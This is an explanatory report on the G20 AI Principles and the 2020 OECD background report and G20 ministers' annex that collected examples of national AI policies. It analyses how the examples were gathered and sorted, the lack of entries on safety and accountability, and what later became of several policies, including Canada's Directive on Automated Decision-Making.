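# The G20's 2020 Examples of National Policies to Advance the G20 AI Principles

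## The G20 AI Principles and the 2020 request for examples

The G20 AI Principles are ten short, non-binding statements on how governments, companies and others should handle artificial intelligence. Ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, issued them in June 2019. The following year Saudi Arabia, which then chaired the forum, asked member and guest governments how they were putting the principles into practice. This led to two documents with similar titles. The longer one, *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), is a background report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty-based body of mostly high-income countries. It names countries and describes their policies. The shorter one is an annex to the declaration that the digital ministers of the G20 (2020) issued on 22 July 2020, and it lists kinds of policy without naming any country.

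### A forum without legal force

The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and became a summit of national leaders during the financial crisis of 2008. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, it has no headquarters or staff. The presidency passes to a different member each year. Members decide by consensus, but their agreements are not legally binding under international law, so each government decides whether to carry them out.

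For that reason, much of a G20 declaration's meaning depends on its verbs. Ministers who "support" a text approve of it, while those who "take note" of it, on the usual diplomatic reading, only acknowledge that it exists.

Unlike the G20, the OECD has a permanent staff that does research and drafts policy standards, and it regularly writes background papers for the G20. Eight of the G20's nineteen countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, are not OECD members. A G20 text based on OECD work therefore brings in governments that have no seat on the OECD's governing council.

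The Digital Economy Task Force was the G20 body of officials that prepared the digital ministers' meetings. Jain, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, traces it to the 2016 Hangzhou summit. The G20 was already sharing examples of digital policies before 2020. Argentina's presidency had set up a G20 Repository of Digital Policies in 2018, and in 2019 ministers named it as one place to share information on AI.

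### The ten items and where they came from

The text began with an expert group that the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form in May 2018. More than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and universities joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, Dubai and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The committee turned the group's output into a draft, and on 22 May 2019 the OECD's governing council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

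Most of the OECD Recommendation on AI became a G20 text eighteen days after the OECD adopted it. G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. Their joint statement (G20, 2019) committed them to a human-centred approach to AI, guided by principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". The statement attached the principles as an annex and described them as non-binding. National leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June, and their declaration (G20, 2019) welcomed the principles and repeated that they were non-binding.

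The annex has two sections. Section 1 holds five values-based principles, mostly addressed to "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active part in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it. Section 2 holds five policy recommendations, addressed to governments. Both documents of 2020 number the items from 1 to 10:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** stakeholders should steer AI towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality.
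2. **Human-centred values and fairness:** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for a human to decide.
3. **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the outcome.
4. **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep them traceable and manage their risks.
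5. **Accountability:** AI actors should answer for how their systems function and for respecting the other four principles.
6. **Research and development:** governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI and in open datasets.
7. **Digital ecosystem:** governments should foster the infrastructure AI needs and safe ways of sharing data.
8. **Policy environment:** governments should consider controlled settings for testing AI systems, and should review the rules that apply to them.
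9. **Human capacity and labour markets:** governments should equip people with skills and support workers whom AI displaces.
10. **International co-operation:** governments should share knowledge, promote global technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI activity.

The G20 copied these items from the OECD almost word for word but left out the material around them. The G20 annex does not define terms such as "AI system", as the OECD text does, so the OECD explained key terms again at the back of its 2020 background report. The G20 also left out the OECD's instruction to its committee to monitor implementation and report back after five years. Item 10 asks governments to gather evidence on progress in implementing the principles, but the annex does not assign this work to any G20 body or set a date for it.

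The OECD "recommends" that adhering governments implement both sections. In the annex issued by the G20 (2019), the ministers added an opening sentence stating that the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations to governments in Section 2. The body of the Tsukuba statement also treats the sections differently, listing the five values-based principles by name and describing the rest as "guidance for consideration by policy makers". In Osaka the leaders welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles" without separating the two sections, so it is unclear whether they meant to go further than their ministers. None of the three texts gives a reason for the weaker endorsement of Section 2.

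The OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and 2024, and the current version no longer fully matches the G20's 2019 wording. The second principle has a new heading that mentions the rule of law and privacy, and the provisions on traceability and risk management have moved from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. The 2020 documents follow the old arrangement.

### The Saudi request and the AI Dialogue

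Saudi Arabia took over the G20 presidency from Japan on 1 December 2019 (Saudi G20 Presidency, *Saudi Arabia assumes 2020 G20 Presidency*, 2019). It brought in the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, as "knowledge partners". The presidency asked task force participants for examples of national AI policies. It asked one question about the principles the G20 had supported and another about the recommendations the G20 had noted, keeping the distinction made in Tsukuba.

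A second strand of work, the G20 AI Dialogue, looked at how the principles apply in particular sectors. The Saudi G20 Presidency's *Summary of Discussions from the G20 AI Dialogue in 2020* describes its three parts: an event on 1 June 2020 called "Trustworthy AI in Pandemic Response", and two short questionnaires to the task force, one on AI in health and one on AI in education. The OECD wrote a background paper for each part. According to the Saudi Gazette's *G20 discusses long-term vision for digital economy* (2020), experts from government, business and universities attended the June event and also discussed whether AI should stay on the G20's agenda for the long term. The task force met online two days after the event.

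According to the presidency's summary, the use of AI in everyday health care was still "extremely limited", although some tools could match average clinicians at tasks such as reading retinal scans. In education, most products served individual learners rather than schools. AI had contributed to the early warning systems that first spotted the new coronavirus, and hospitals were using it to identify cases from lung scans. But participants saw little evidence yet on whether many of these tools worked, and they wanted more research and evaluation.

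Much of the discussion concerned personal data. Health and education systems need a lot of it to get good results from AI, and patients or families who distrust the safeguards have reason not to share it. The suggestions included that governments be clearer about trade-offs, especially where developers under pressure put one principle ahead of another (such as privacy over transparency), and that they monitor the effects of AI applications they roll out quickly in a crisis.

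At the event, the C20, the G20's civil society group, argued that phone-based contact tracing helps only as part of an existing public health system with staff, testing and manual tracing, and only if most of the population adopts it. It said that a country relying on phone-based tracing alone would reduce access to essential services for elderly people and people living in poverty. The presidency's summary lists contact tracing among the uses of AI but omits this objection.

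The Dialogue contributed only a little to the collection of examples. The OECD included some health cases from it in a box in the background report.

### Two documents with similar titles

The main product of the Saudi request was the set of examples, and here it is easy to mix up who wrote what.

| | Background report | Ministers' annex |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Examples of AI National Policies* | *Examples of National Policies to Advance the G20 AI Principles* |
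| Author | The OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation | The Digital Economy Task Force under the Saudi presidency, with OECD support |
| Length | 74 pages | Three pages |
| Countries | Names them and describes their policies | Names none |
| Status | Input to the task force's discussions | Annex 1 to the digital ministers' declaration |

People close to the process did not clearly distinguish the OECD's report from the ministers' annex. In its summary of the Dialogue, the Saudi presidency gave the OECD's report the annex's title, with "Background Report" added at the end. In an early notice, the *CAIDP Update*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that advises governments on technology policy, credited the task force with preparing the report and reaching its findings.

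Attributing the background report's findings to the G20 is a substantive error, because they belong to the OECD. The report's front matter states that its opinions do not necessarily represent the official views of OECD or G20 member countries. Its observation that few policies focus mainly on safety or accountability is the judgement of OECD staff, and no government endorsed it. The ministers' annex has a different disclaimer, which states that listing an example there does not mean that G20 countries endorse the policy.

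Both documents also explain, in nearly the same words, that countries put forward policies that have the aim or effect of "implementing" (in the OECD's version) or "advancing" (in the ministers' version) the G20 AI Principles. The OECD uses both words elsewhere, so the change may mean little, but "advance" is the weaker verb, and ministers chose it for their own commitment in the declaration.

### How ministers and leaders received the examples

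On 22 July 2020 the digital ministers extended their support to section 2 of the G20 AI Principles, whose recommendations the Tsukuba text had only "noted" in 2019. In paragraph 7 of their declaration, they "support the G20 AI Principles" and specify that this includes both sections 1 and 2, giving each its full title. The OECD had argued for section 2 in its background report, calling the recommendations "highly relevant" to trustworthy AI. This may have contributed to the change, but the ministers did not explain it.

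In the same paragraph, each member commits to advancing the principles "in accordance with national priorities". This goes further than taking note of them, but a government can meet the commitment by working on whichever principles it already cares about, at its own pace. The declaration's paragraphs on AI contain no deadline or request for progress reports.

Paragraph 8 then introduces the examples as "a first step" and again uses a weaker verb. Ministers "note" the AI annex but "welcome" the declaration's other three annexes, which deal with smart mobility, measurement of the digital economy, and digital security. They also note a Saudi paper on helping businesses go digital during the pandemic, and in paragraph 9 they welcome the June event on AI but only note the written summary of the Dialogue.

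Neither the declaration nor the background report gives a reason for the difference. The OECD's authorship of the background work does not explain it, since the mobility and measurement annexes are based on OECD reports with the same disclaimer. The format does not explain it either, since the security annex also contains examples that governments supplied.

The leaders kept the distinction four months later in paragraph 19 of the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), from the Riyadh summit of 21 and 22 November. They promised to continue promoting discussions on innovation and a human-centred approach to AI, "taking note of" the examples, but welcomed the other three digital documents. The paragraph mentions the G20 AI Principles only in the annex's title and does not repeat the support for both sections that ministers gave in July.

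## How the examples were collected and sorted

The OECD's background report reprints the Saudi presidency's two questions. On the values-based principles, the presidency asked each government for up to two "national policy actions", such as strategies, guidance or legislation, that "aim at, or have the effect of" supporting one or more of the principles in its country. The question on the five policy recommendations was looser, as a government could choose any of the five and name up to two "actions/orientations" that "may support" trustworthy AI, nationally or internationally.

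Each government could therefore offer at most four examples and did not have to cover all ten items. Many entries also give a budget, a responsible ministry and the intended beneficiaries, so the full form probably had questions about those too. But neither of the two questions that the OECD calls "core" covered whether a policy was in force, whether it had worked, or what had gone wrong with it.

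The phrase "or have the effect of" allowed governments to submit policies they had adopted without the G20 AI Principles in mind, including policies that predated the principles. Spain submitted a plan for language technologies that had started in 2015. Mexico submitted PROSOFT, a programme that began by supporting the software industry, expanded to other industries in 2016 and later funded two AI innovation centres. Both have full entries in the background report.

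### Who answered, and how the OECD filled the gaps

Seventeen of the nineteen G20 countries responded: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Commission did too. The OECD names Singapore, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among the guests that responded. The United Arab Emirates' two main entries come from the emirate of Dubai.

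That leaves two members, India and South Africa, and one guest, Jordan. The OECD took material on India from OECD.AI, its online database of national AI policies. It had no information for South Africa or Jordan.

The OECD is inconsistent about which gaps it filled from OECD.AI. Beside the survey questions, it says the actions shown for the European Union and India draw on OECD.AI, and in the note to Table A it adds Russia. But it also lists Russia and the European Commission among those that submitted responses.

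Russia and the European Commission most likely both responded, and OECD staff then added items from the database. Footnotes to two Russian items, a digital economy programme and a technical committee on AI standards, link to OECD.AI pages. The EU column of Table A also contains several items that have no entry in the body of the report, such as the Open Data Directive. The OECD does not label its entries by origin, so readers cannot assume that Russia or the Commission submitted everything listed under its name.

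Some countries have more than the four examples allowed. Turkey has five separate entries, and Russia has two full entries and six shorter items. The OECD does not explain whether these governments exceeded the limit or its staff added material. Some entries are not national policies. Those under international co-operation include work by UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and the launch of OECD.AI.

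### The sorting rule and Table A

The OECD placed each example under the one of the ten items that the responding country had indicated. Where a country had not specified an item, OECD staff chose one based on the "key features" of the policy. They did not record which examples they had assigned themselves.

Most policies relate to several items, but each has only one full entry, so the heading it appears under is partly an editorial choice. Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data appears under policy environment, although the OECD's summary of it singles out its contribution to human capacity. The American plan for AI technical standards has its full entry under inclusive growth, but Table A lists it under policy environment. Counting the entries under each heading is therefore a poor way to measure how much attention governments gave to a principle.

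Table A partly makes up for this, because a policy can appear in several rows. Its rows are the ten items, and its 25 columns are the nineteen countries, the European Union and five guests. Bold type marks "key implementation examples" and italics mark "other elements". The table is best read in the PDF, since copied text loses the bold and italics and runs neighbouring columns together.

The wording of the cells matters as much as the typeface. Some cells name a particular policy, while others record only that a broader document "addressed" the subject or that a future one will. Indonesia and Italy had not finished their national AI strategies, and for both countries the cells for research, digital ecosystem, policy environment and human capacity read "To be addressed in National AI Strategy".

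### One example followed through: Canada's Directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These are decisions under legal powers that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), the minister for digital government launched the Directive on 4 March 2019, eleven weeks before the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI. The Directive therefore qualified because it had the effect of supporting the G20 AI Principles, not because Canada created it to carry them out.

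The Directive has a full entry in the background report, under transparency and explainability. Departments must disclose their use of automated decisions and explain individual decisions to the people affected. They must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, and publish the results. The OECD also mentions peer review, staff training, monitoring, the release of source code by default (with exemptions), and consequences for departments that do not comply.

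The entry does not explain how the questionnaire determines a department's duties. The answers produce a percentage score, which puts the system at one of four impact levels. In the current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a score of up to 25% means little or no impact and a score above 75% means very high impact. Duties increase with the level. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper levels. A system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

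Table A reduces all this to three cells in Canada's column. The cell for transparency and explainability names the Directive, and the cells for robustness, security and safety and for accountability each read "Addressed in Directive". The column does not mention the impact assessment.

The ministers' annex also omits the country's name. Under transparency and explainability, the G20 ministers list "issuing directives and guidelines for AI implementation", including for automated decisions, and seeking compatibility with "transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness". The OECD's entry on Canada lists the same four principles in the same order, so this bullet almost certainly comes from it. The annex's bullets on safety and accountability also mention "directives and guidelines", much as Table A refers back to the Directive.

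By this point the example has lost most of what another government would need to copy it. The annex groups directives and guidelines in the same phrase, without indicating that one of the underlying policies binds departments and carries penalties. It also omits the duty to publish an impact assessment, and its closest suggestion is to draft guides for self-assessment.

### The Directive since 2020

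The Directive is still in force, and Canada has revised it several times. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced changes from a third review, which took effect on 25 April 2023. The amended text requires departments to test the data and the model for unintended bias, and to analyse how a system affects different groups. It gave departments extra time to make existing systems comply.

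The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ways to verify whether departments comply. IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, reports in an undated post, *Policy Summer Reading List*, that the Secretariat had just updated the Directive, probably as a result of this review.

The Directive now covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025. It applies to generative AI, simpler rule-based software, and systems that only give an official a score or a summary. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, although the guide urges departments to comply as far as they can when using those systems. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department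 modifies them significantly.

By August 2024, Canadian agencies had published 22 impact assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Departments have kept updating them. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the border agency's record for a remote reporting programme changed in February 2026. We can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems needed an assessment, though 22 looks low for about 97 institutions.

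Nobody could have answered that question from the 2020 documents, because departments did not have to comply until 1 April 2020, less than four months before the ministers issued their annex.

### What self-selected examples can support

The collection is good evidence that in early 2020 these governments had or were planning policies that they were willing to present as fitting the G20 AI Principles, but much weaker evidence that they were following the principles.

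Governments chose what to submit, and a government asked to highlight two policies has little reason to pick one that failed or fits poorly with the principles. The OECD did not compare the submissions with policies that governments left out, and a policy did not have to pass any test to be listed. A simple count would therefore treat every listed policy as a step towards trustworthy AI. This would include a forthcoming Russian standard on "Means of Monitoring Human Behaviour and Predicting People's Intentions", which the OECD lists under policy environment. The OECD describes the standard as a way to enable systems that predict human behaviour, and does not discuss what this might mean for privacy or autonomy, both of which the second principle protects.

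The collection also cannot show that the principles changed what governments did, since policies already in place could qualify. The Center for AI and Digital Policy described the background report as the first that "attempts to assess the implementation" of the OECD's principles by G20 countries, which credits the exercise with more than the method supports. The OECD partly encouraged that reading, because the title of Table A refers to actions that countries took "to implement the G20 AI Principles", even though the survey did not require policies to have been adopted for that purpose.

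Counting filled cells would also be misleading, because a broad plan that has not been carried out can fill more of the table than a narrow rule in force. Argentina's National Plan for AI fills nine of the ten cells in the country's column, although the OECD describes the plan as "pending implementation". Canada's Directive, which sets mandatory requirements, fills three.

Some of the text was also out of date. One British entry describes the government as still working towards a data and AI ethics body, while another entry dates the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to 2018. The OECD seems to have printed at least some descriptions without reconciling them.

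Very few entries contain results, and those results provide little evidence about the principles. The OECD repeats figures from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs Canada's national AI strategy, showing that new start-ups rose by 27% in a year and venture capital for AI firms by 51%. These are national trends reported by the body that runs the programme, with no estimate of what would have happened without it. In Germany, early findings from a study by IBM and the trade union ver.di suggested that a chatbot had not replaced any human work at one large company. This is closer to a test of a policy concern, but the study covered only that company, and IBM made the AI program being tested.

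The OECD and the ministers can reasonably reply to much of this that they never set out to audit anyone. The OECD warns that the examples are "only a sample" of what countries were doing and calls Table A "stylised" and "non-exhaustive". It adds that very few of the policies had run long enough to evaluate, and recommends that governments plan for evaluation from the start. The ministers describe their list as a "source of knowledge exchange" that is "not meant to be prescriptive". A self-selected sample can be useful for that purpose. For example, an official drafting rules for automated decisions can learn from the Canadian entry even if it isn't typical of Canadian policy.

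This reply works better for the background report than for the ministers' annex, where the official would not learn that the example was Canadian. It is also incomplete, because the OECD wanted countries to learn from "less effective" approaches as well as good ones, but the survey did not prompt governments to report the less effective ones. The OECD also drew general observations about which principles receive the most attention. Each government was asked for at most four submissions, so those observations describe what governments chose to present, which may differ a lot from their AI policy as a whole.

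## What the examples show

The OECD's background report has 56 full entries on national AI policies. None appears under the principles of accountability or of robustness, security and safety. The OECD concluded that few policies focused mainly on these two principles. That is correct, but the report's layout makes the gap look larger than it was.

### A count by principle

The OECD gave each of the ten items its own part of the report. In each part, it prints the text of the principle, explains the terms and the reasoning, argues why governments should act, and then gives examples. A full entry has a heading with the country and the policy's name, a summary linking the policy to one or more principles, and usually a longer description. Three parts also have a bulleted list of "other examples".

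The OECD's explanations are often more precise than the entries. The OECD notes that the transparency principle does not generally require disclosing source code or datasets, and that making a system explainable can reduce its accuracy or raise costs for small firms. Under robustness, it distinguishes traceability (keeping records of where data came from and how it was cleaned) from explainability. It also distinguishes accountability from legal liability. Accountable organisations, it says, make sure their systems work properly and can demonstrate this, for example with documentation or an audit.

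The passages addressed to governments mostly give reasons to act, with little detail on how. For example, the OECD warns that hackers could remotely change a driverless car's settings, and that a system that causes only minor harm may still need to be very robust if it harms many people. Where a list of examples should follow, there is only a sentence stating that there were none.

The table counts the examples under each item. Its last column counts the kinds of policy that the G20 ministers listed in their annex.

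| Item | Full entries | "Other examples" | Kinds of policy in the ministers' annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Human-centred values and fairness | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Transparency and explainability | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Robustness, security and safety | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Accountability | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Research and development | 11 | 1 | 6 |
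| 7. Digital ecosystem | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 8. Policy environment | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 9. Human capacity and labour markets | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10. International co-operation | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **56** | **16** | **29** |

The entries vary greatly in length. The one on Singapore's governance framework takes up more than a page, while one on a Saudi research centre has two sentences. At least half of the 20 entries under inclusive growth are general national AI strategies or plans, which are broad enough to fit under almost any heading.

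### What governments submitted

Korea's national strategy fits its heading only loosely. The government wanted Korea to rise from tenth to third place in a world ranking of digital competitiveness by 2030, gain KRW 455 trillion in economic output from AI, and enter the top ten countries for quality of life. It planned to spend KRW 1.4 trillion a year on 100 tasks. The strategy also promised retraining, a stronger safety net for workers and AI ethics guidelines, but none of its three headline targets measures whether AI systems are safe or fair.

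Germany has one of the largest programmes in the report and one of the most specific. Its AI strategy, adopted in November 2018, came with EUR 1 billion in federal money for 2019 and 2020. The government intended to provide around EUR 3 billion by 2025, and expected business, science and the federal states to double the total. In April 2019 the research ministry launched a call for projects to make machine learning more explainable, and funded ten of them with a total of EUR 11 million. That is less than half a percent of the EUR 3 billion, but the call is much easier to connect to a particular principle than the strategy.

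China and Singapore both submitted ethical guidance, at different levels of detail. China's science ministry published eight governance principles in June 2019, including fairness, respect for privacy, "safety and controllability" and "agile governance". The entry gives no procedure for applying them. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in January 2019 and revised a year later, tells companies what to consider in four areas:

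- internal governance
- how far humans should be involved in a decision
- the management of operations
- communication with customers and others

More than 60 organisations contributed to the framework's self-assessment guide, and companies' own cases show how they used the framework. Neither country's entry mentions a penalty for ignoring the guidance.

The American entry on regulation, a draft memorandum on how federal agencies should regulate AI in the private sector, was by contrast meant to limit "regulatory overreach" and reduce uncertainty that could hold back innovation, according to the OECD. The OECD nevertheless called it "strongly aligned" with all five values-based principles. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published the draft in January 2020. The Federal Register notice for OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial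 Intelligence Applications* (2020) asked for comments by 13 March.

The same heading also includes the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, which proposed new rules for high-risk AI systems. The US government was mainly worried about too much regulation, while the Commission was mainly worried about too little trust in AI and differing national rules. The G20 document lists both policies as examples of advancing the G20 AI Principles, which suggests that the principles did little to settle the main disagreement about AI regulation at the time.

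Argentina's National Plan for AI had an elaborate structure but no confirmed funding. It covered the period to 2030 and involved several ministries, 20 technical teams and two committees. It also provided for an AI ethics committee and AI projects in ten institutions. The plan was "pending implementation", and the science ministry had asked for a budget line in 2020.

The sums in the report can't be added together because some are annual, some cover several years, and some were only requests. For example, the US administration had committed in its budget request to doubling non-defence spending on AI research from nearly USD 1 billion by 2022. Dubai had budgeted a much smaller sum, AED 1 million, for a four-month test of whether artificial data could replace sensitive records.

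A separate box covers health, with examples from 13 countries and a joint group of two UN agencies. Turkey was working on a system that would ask patients about their symptoms before an appointment. Some examples had little to do with AI yet. Germany mentioned openIMIS, open-source software for managing health insurance that reached more than three million people in five countries, but AI was only something that might be added later.

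### The gap on safety and accountability

The empty headings seem to conflict with Table A, where most cells in the rows for safety and accountability are filled in. Germany and Korea have "Addressed in AI Strategy" in both rows, the United Kingdom has a reference to its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Turkey and Spain have "To be addressed in National AI Strategy".

The table credits many countries under safety and accountability, but no policy has its full entry under those headings. This is possible because each policy has only one full entry but can appear in several rows of the table. For example, a national strategy with a few paragraphs on safety can have its full entry under inclusive growth, while the table also credits the country under safety. Many governments therefore mentioned safety and accountability somewhere, but none put forward a policy mainly for that purpose.

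A filled cell can also be weak evidence that a policy advances the principle. The Saudi entry on the country's data and AI authority deals with accountability partly by stating that the authority "is accountable for the national data and AI agenda". That makes an agency responsible for a policy, whereas the principle is that those who build or use AI systems should answer for how the systems work. Turkey's AI Technology Roadmap "particularly supports" robustness and accountability, according to the OECD's summary, but the description is about choosing research themes and industries to invest in. Some of China's entries may be in the wrong cells, since "safety and controllability" seems to be in the row for transparency and "shared responsibility" in the row for safety.

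On the other hand, the report contains more safety work than the two zeros suggest:

- The American research plan, listed under research and development, has the safety and security of AI systems as one of eight priorities.
- The American plan for technical standards, listed under inclusive growth, includes safety and risk management among its nine areas.
- A forthcoming Russian standard for software that spots illegal items in airport X-rays, listed under policy environment, was meant to make test results more reliable.
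- The Saudi health ministry required extensive clinical testing and formal sign-off before it adopted any clinical AI. This appears only in the health box, although it is one of the few actual safety requirements in the report.

Canada's Directive, the only full entry under transparency, also has provisions on both subjects.

The OECD's wording is consistent with most of this. It observed that few policies "place a primary focus" on safety and accountability, and asked whether governments might give them more emphasis as their policies matured. That seems fair, because in early 2020 the surveyed governments mostly treated the two principles as parts of something broader. The OECD's comparison with inclusive growth is less convincing, since so many general strategies were listed under that heading. It could also have noted that few policies focused primarily on transparency, which had only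 one entry of its own.

The survey can't show how much governments were doing about AI safety overall, partly because of the limit on examples. Safety rules for cars, medical devices or aircraft may also apply to AI without anyone thinking of them as AI policy. The OECD points out that consumer protection law already defines some unreasonable safety risks.

### New policies and a preference for research

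Research and development has 11 full entries, more than any other policy recommendation. The OECD inferred that governments thought "much more progress can be achieved with the technology itself". Another possible reason is that most governments already had agencies that fund research, and giving them more money is easier than agreeing on new rules.

The OECD hoped that governments would use public research to make progress on explainability, fairness and accountability. A minority of the 11 entries clearly described such research. Besides the German call for projects, Singapore had given a law school SGD 4.5 million to study the governance of AI and data, and the American plan included research on ethical and legal questions. Korea's research strategy, funded at KRW 400 billion a year, focused instead on domestic competitiveness. Brazil planned eight research centres to work on health, agriculture,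 industry and smart cities.

The policies were also very new. At least nine of the 20 entries under inclusive growth described unfinished work, such as a draft, a consultation, or a plan awaiting approval or implementation. The OECD suggested collecting practical cases from companies in the meantime, as Singapore was doing, and developing technical standards so that governments could measure how AI systems perform.

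Many of the policies address more than one principle, which the OECD took as consistent with the principles reinforcing each other. But any set of broad principles would probably overlap in this way when matched against broad strategies, so the overlap is weak evidence about whether these principles work well together.

### What the ministers kept

The G20 ministers' annex repeats several of these observations, including the point about policies that cover several principles. It describes most of the policies as recent or still in development, notes that few have existed long enough to evaluate, and concludes that governments could learn from each other.

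The annex omits the country names, the budgets, and the finding about safety and accountability. It also leaves out the OECD's advice to build evaluation into policies from the start, which would have been useful to governments still drafting their policies.

The ministers filled the two headings that the OECD's background report had left empty, safety and accountability. Under both, they list the same two kinds of policy, which are covering the subject in directives and guidelines and encouraging research into practical tools. This closely follows the OECD's remark that some policies dealt with the two principles through broad strategies or research. The OECD made that remark to explain why it had no examples, but the ministers' annex lists much the same content as examples. Someone who read only the annex would find as many kinds of policy under safety as under transparency or digital ecosystem,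 and would have no reason to suspect a gap.

Neither document explains the omission. The format may be the reason, since a list of things governments are doing has no obvious place for things they aren't doing. Another possible reason is that a text needing everyone's consent was unlikely to include even mild criticism. The available evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

The ministers were also cautious about regulation. Under policy environment, they list advisory councils, national AI centres and guidance for regulators. Their wording on guidance is close to the OECD's description of the American draft, including on regulatory certainty and innovation. No item in the annex mentions new legislation on AI, although the European Commission was consulting on it at the time. The annex also omits Korea's regulatory sandbox, which let companies test products under a temporary waiver, even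 though the eighth principle says governments should consider controlled testing.

### Three unfinished policies since 2020

The White Paper, the American draft and Argentina's plan were all unfinished when the OECD described them, and they have since had very different histories.

The European Commission followed the White Paper with a proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies in stages, starting with bans on certain uses of AI in February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The White Paper, which the OECD had placed under inclusive growth, thus led to binding rules on subjects for which the OECD had found no examples.

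The American guidance became final on 17 November 2020, as memorandum M-21-06. *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the final text "reasoned" but raises concerns about its long-term effect on AI regulation. According to *White House*, a summary on the AI-Regulation website, the memorandum told agencies to write plans that identified their legal powers over AI, reported regulatory barriers that stakeholders had identified, and listed any regulation they were planning or considering.

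M-21-06 has outlasted several later policies. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and that April OMB replaced two 2024 memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists M-21-06 among the 14 laws, orders and guidance documents that GAO searched for current requirements on agencies. The list also includes the 2019 executive order behind the American AI Initiative, another of the OECD's entries. M-21-06's inclusion suggests that it was still in effect in mid-2025, but doesn't show that agencies were doing much with it.

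Argentina's 2019 plan is harder to trace. In July 2025, the country's Library of Congress published *Inteligencia artificial*, a guide to AI law and policy. According to the guide, Argentina had no comprehensive AI law. The main AI measures it lists as in force date from 2021 to 2023 and include an AI programme, recommendations for trustworthy AI, and a programme on transparency and personal data. The 2019 plan is not listed, but the guide includes only the most important measures, so the omission doesn't prove that the government had dropped the plan.

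The foreign ministry still cites the 2019 plan as part of the country's effort to become a centre for AI. Cancillería Argentina's *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the plan's aims and later measures, including a 2024 programme for AI in the justice system and tax benefits for large investments. It also reports that OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 with an Argentine company, Sur Energy, for a data centre that could cost up to USD 25 billion. It is unclear how much of the 2019 plan the government carried out.

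## OECD.AI and later G20 work on AI

The OECD launched OECD.AI, its AI Policy Observatory, on 27 February 2020. If it is kept current, a database like this can record what later became of a policy such as Argentina's plan, which a report finished in 2020 can't do. The background report includes the site twice, as a place where governments can look up each other's policies and as an example of international co-operation under the tenth principle.

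### A database that keeps changing

OECD.AI also offers statistics, analysis and a monitor of AI incidents, but its database of national AI policies most closely resembles the 2020 exercise. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), written for the OECD's governing council, describes how entries are collected. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new policies through a structured survey, including details such as budgets and target groups. OECD analysts also add and edit entries.

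*The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), the database's entry on itself, shows the format. It gives the status as active, the start year as 2019 and the legal force as non-binding. A national contact point added the entry on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December 2025, but the overview still read "To be determined". The status field improves on the core questions of the 2020 survey, though the entry has no field for results.

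In 2021 the database held over 600 initiatives from over 60 countries, according to Perset's slides on *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*. By January 2024 it held 1,020 from 70 jurisdictions. It seems to have grown little over the next year, since OECD.AI's page *National AI policies & strategies* still said "over 1000" in March 2025. The OECD then replaced the database with a redesigned version, the Policy Navigator. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* put the new total at over 1,300, including initiatives from international organisations. By mid-2026 the total was over 2,000, from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the questions and answers on OECD.AI's *AI Policy Toolkit*.

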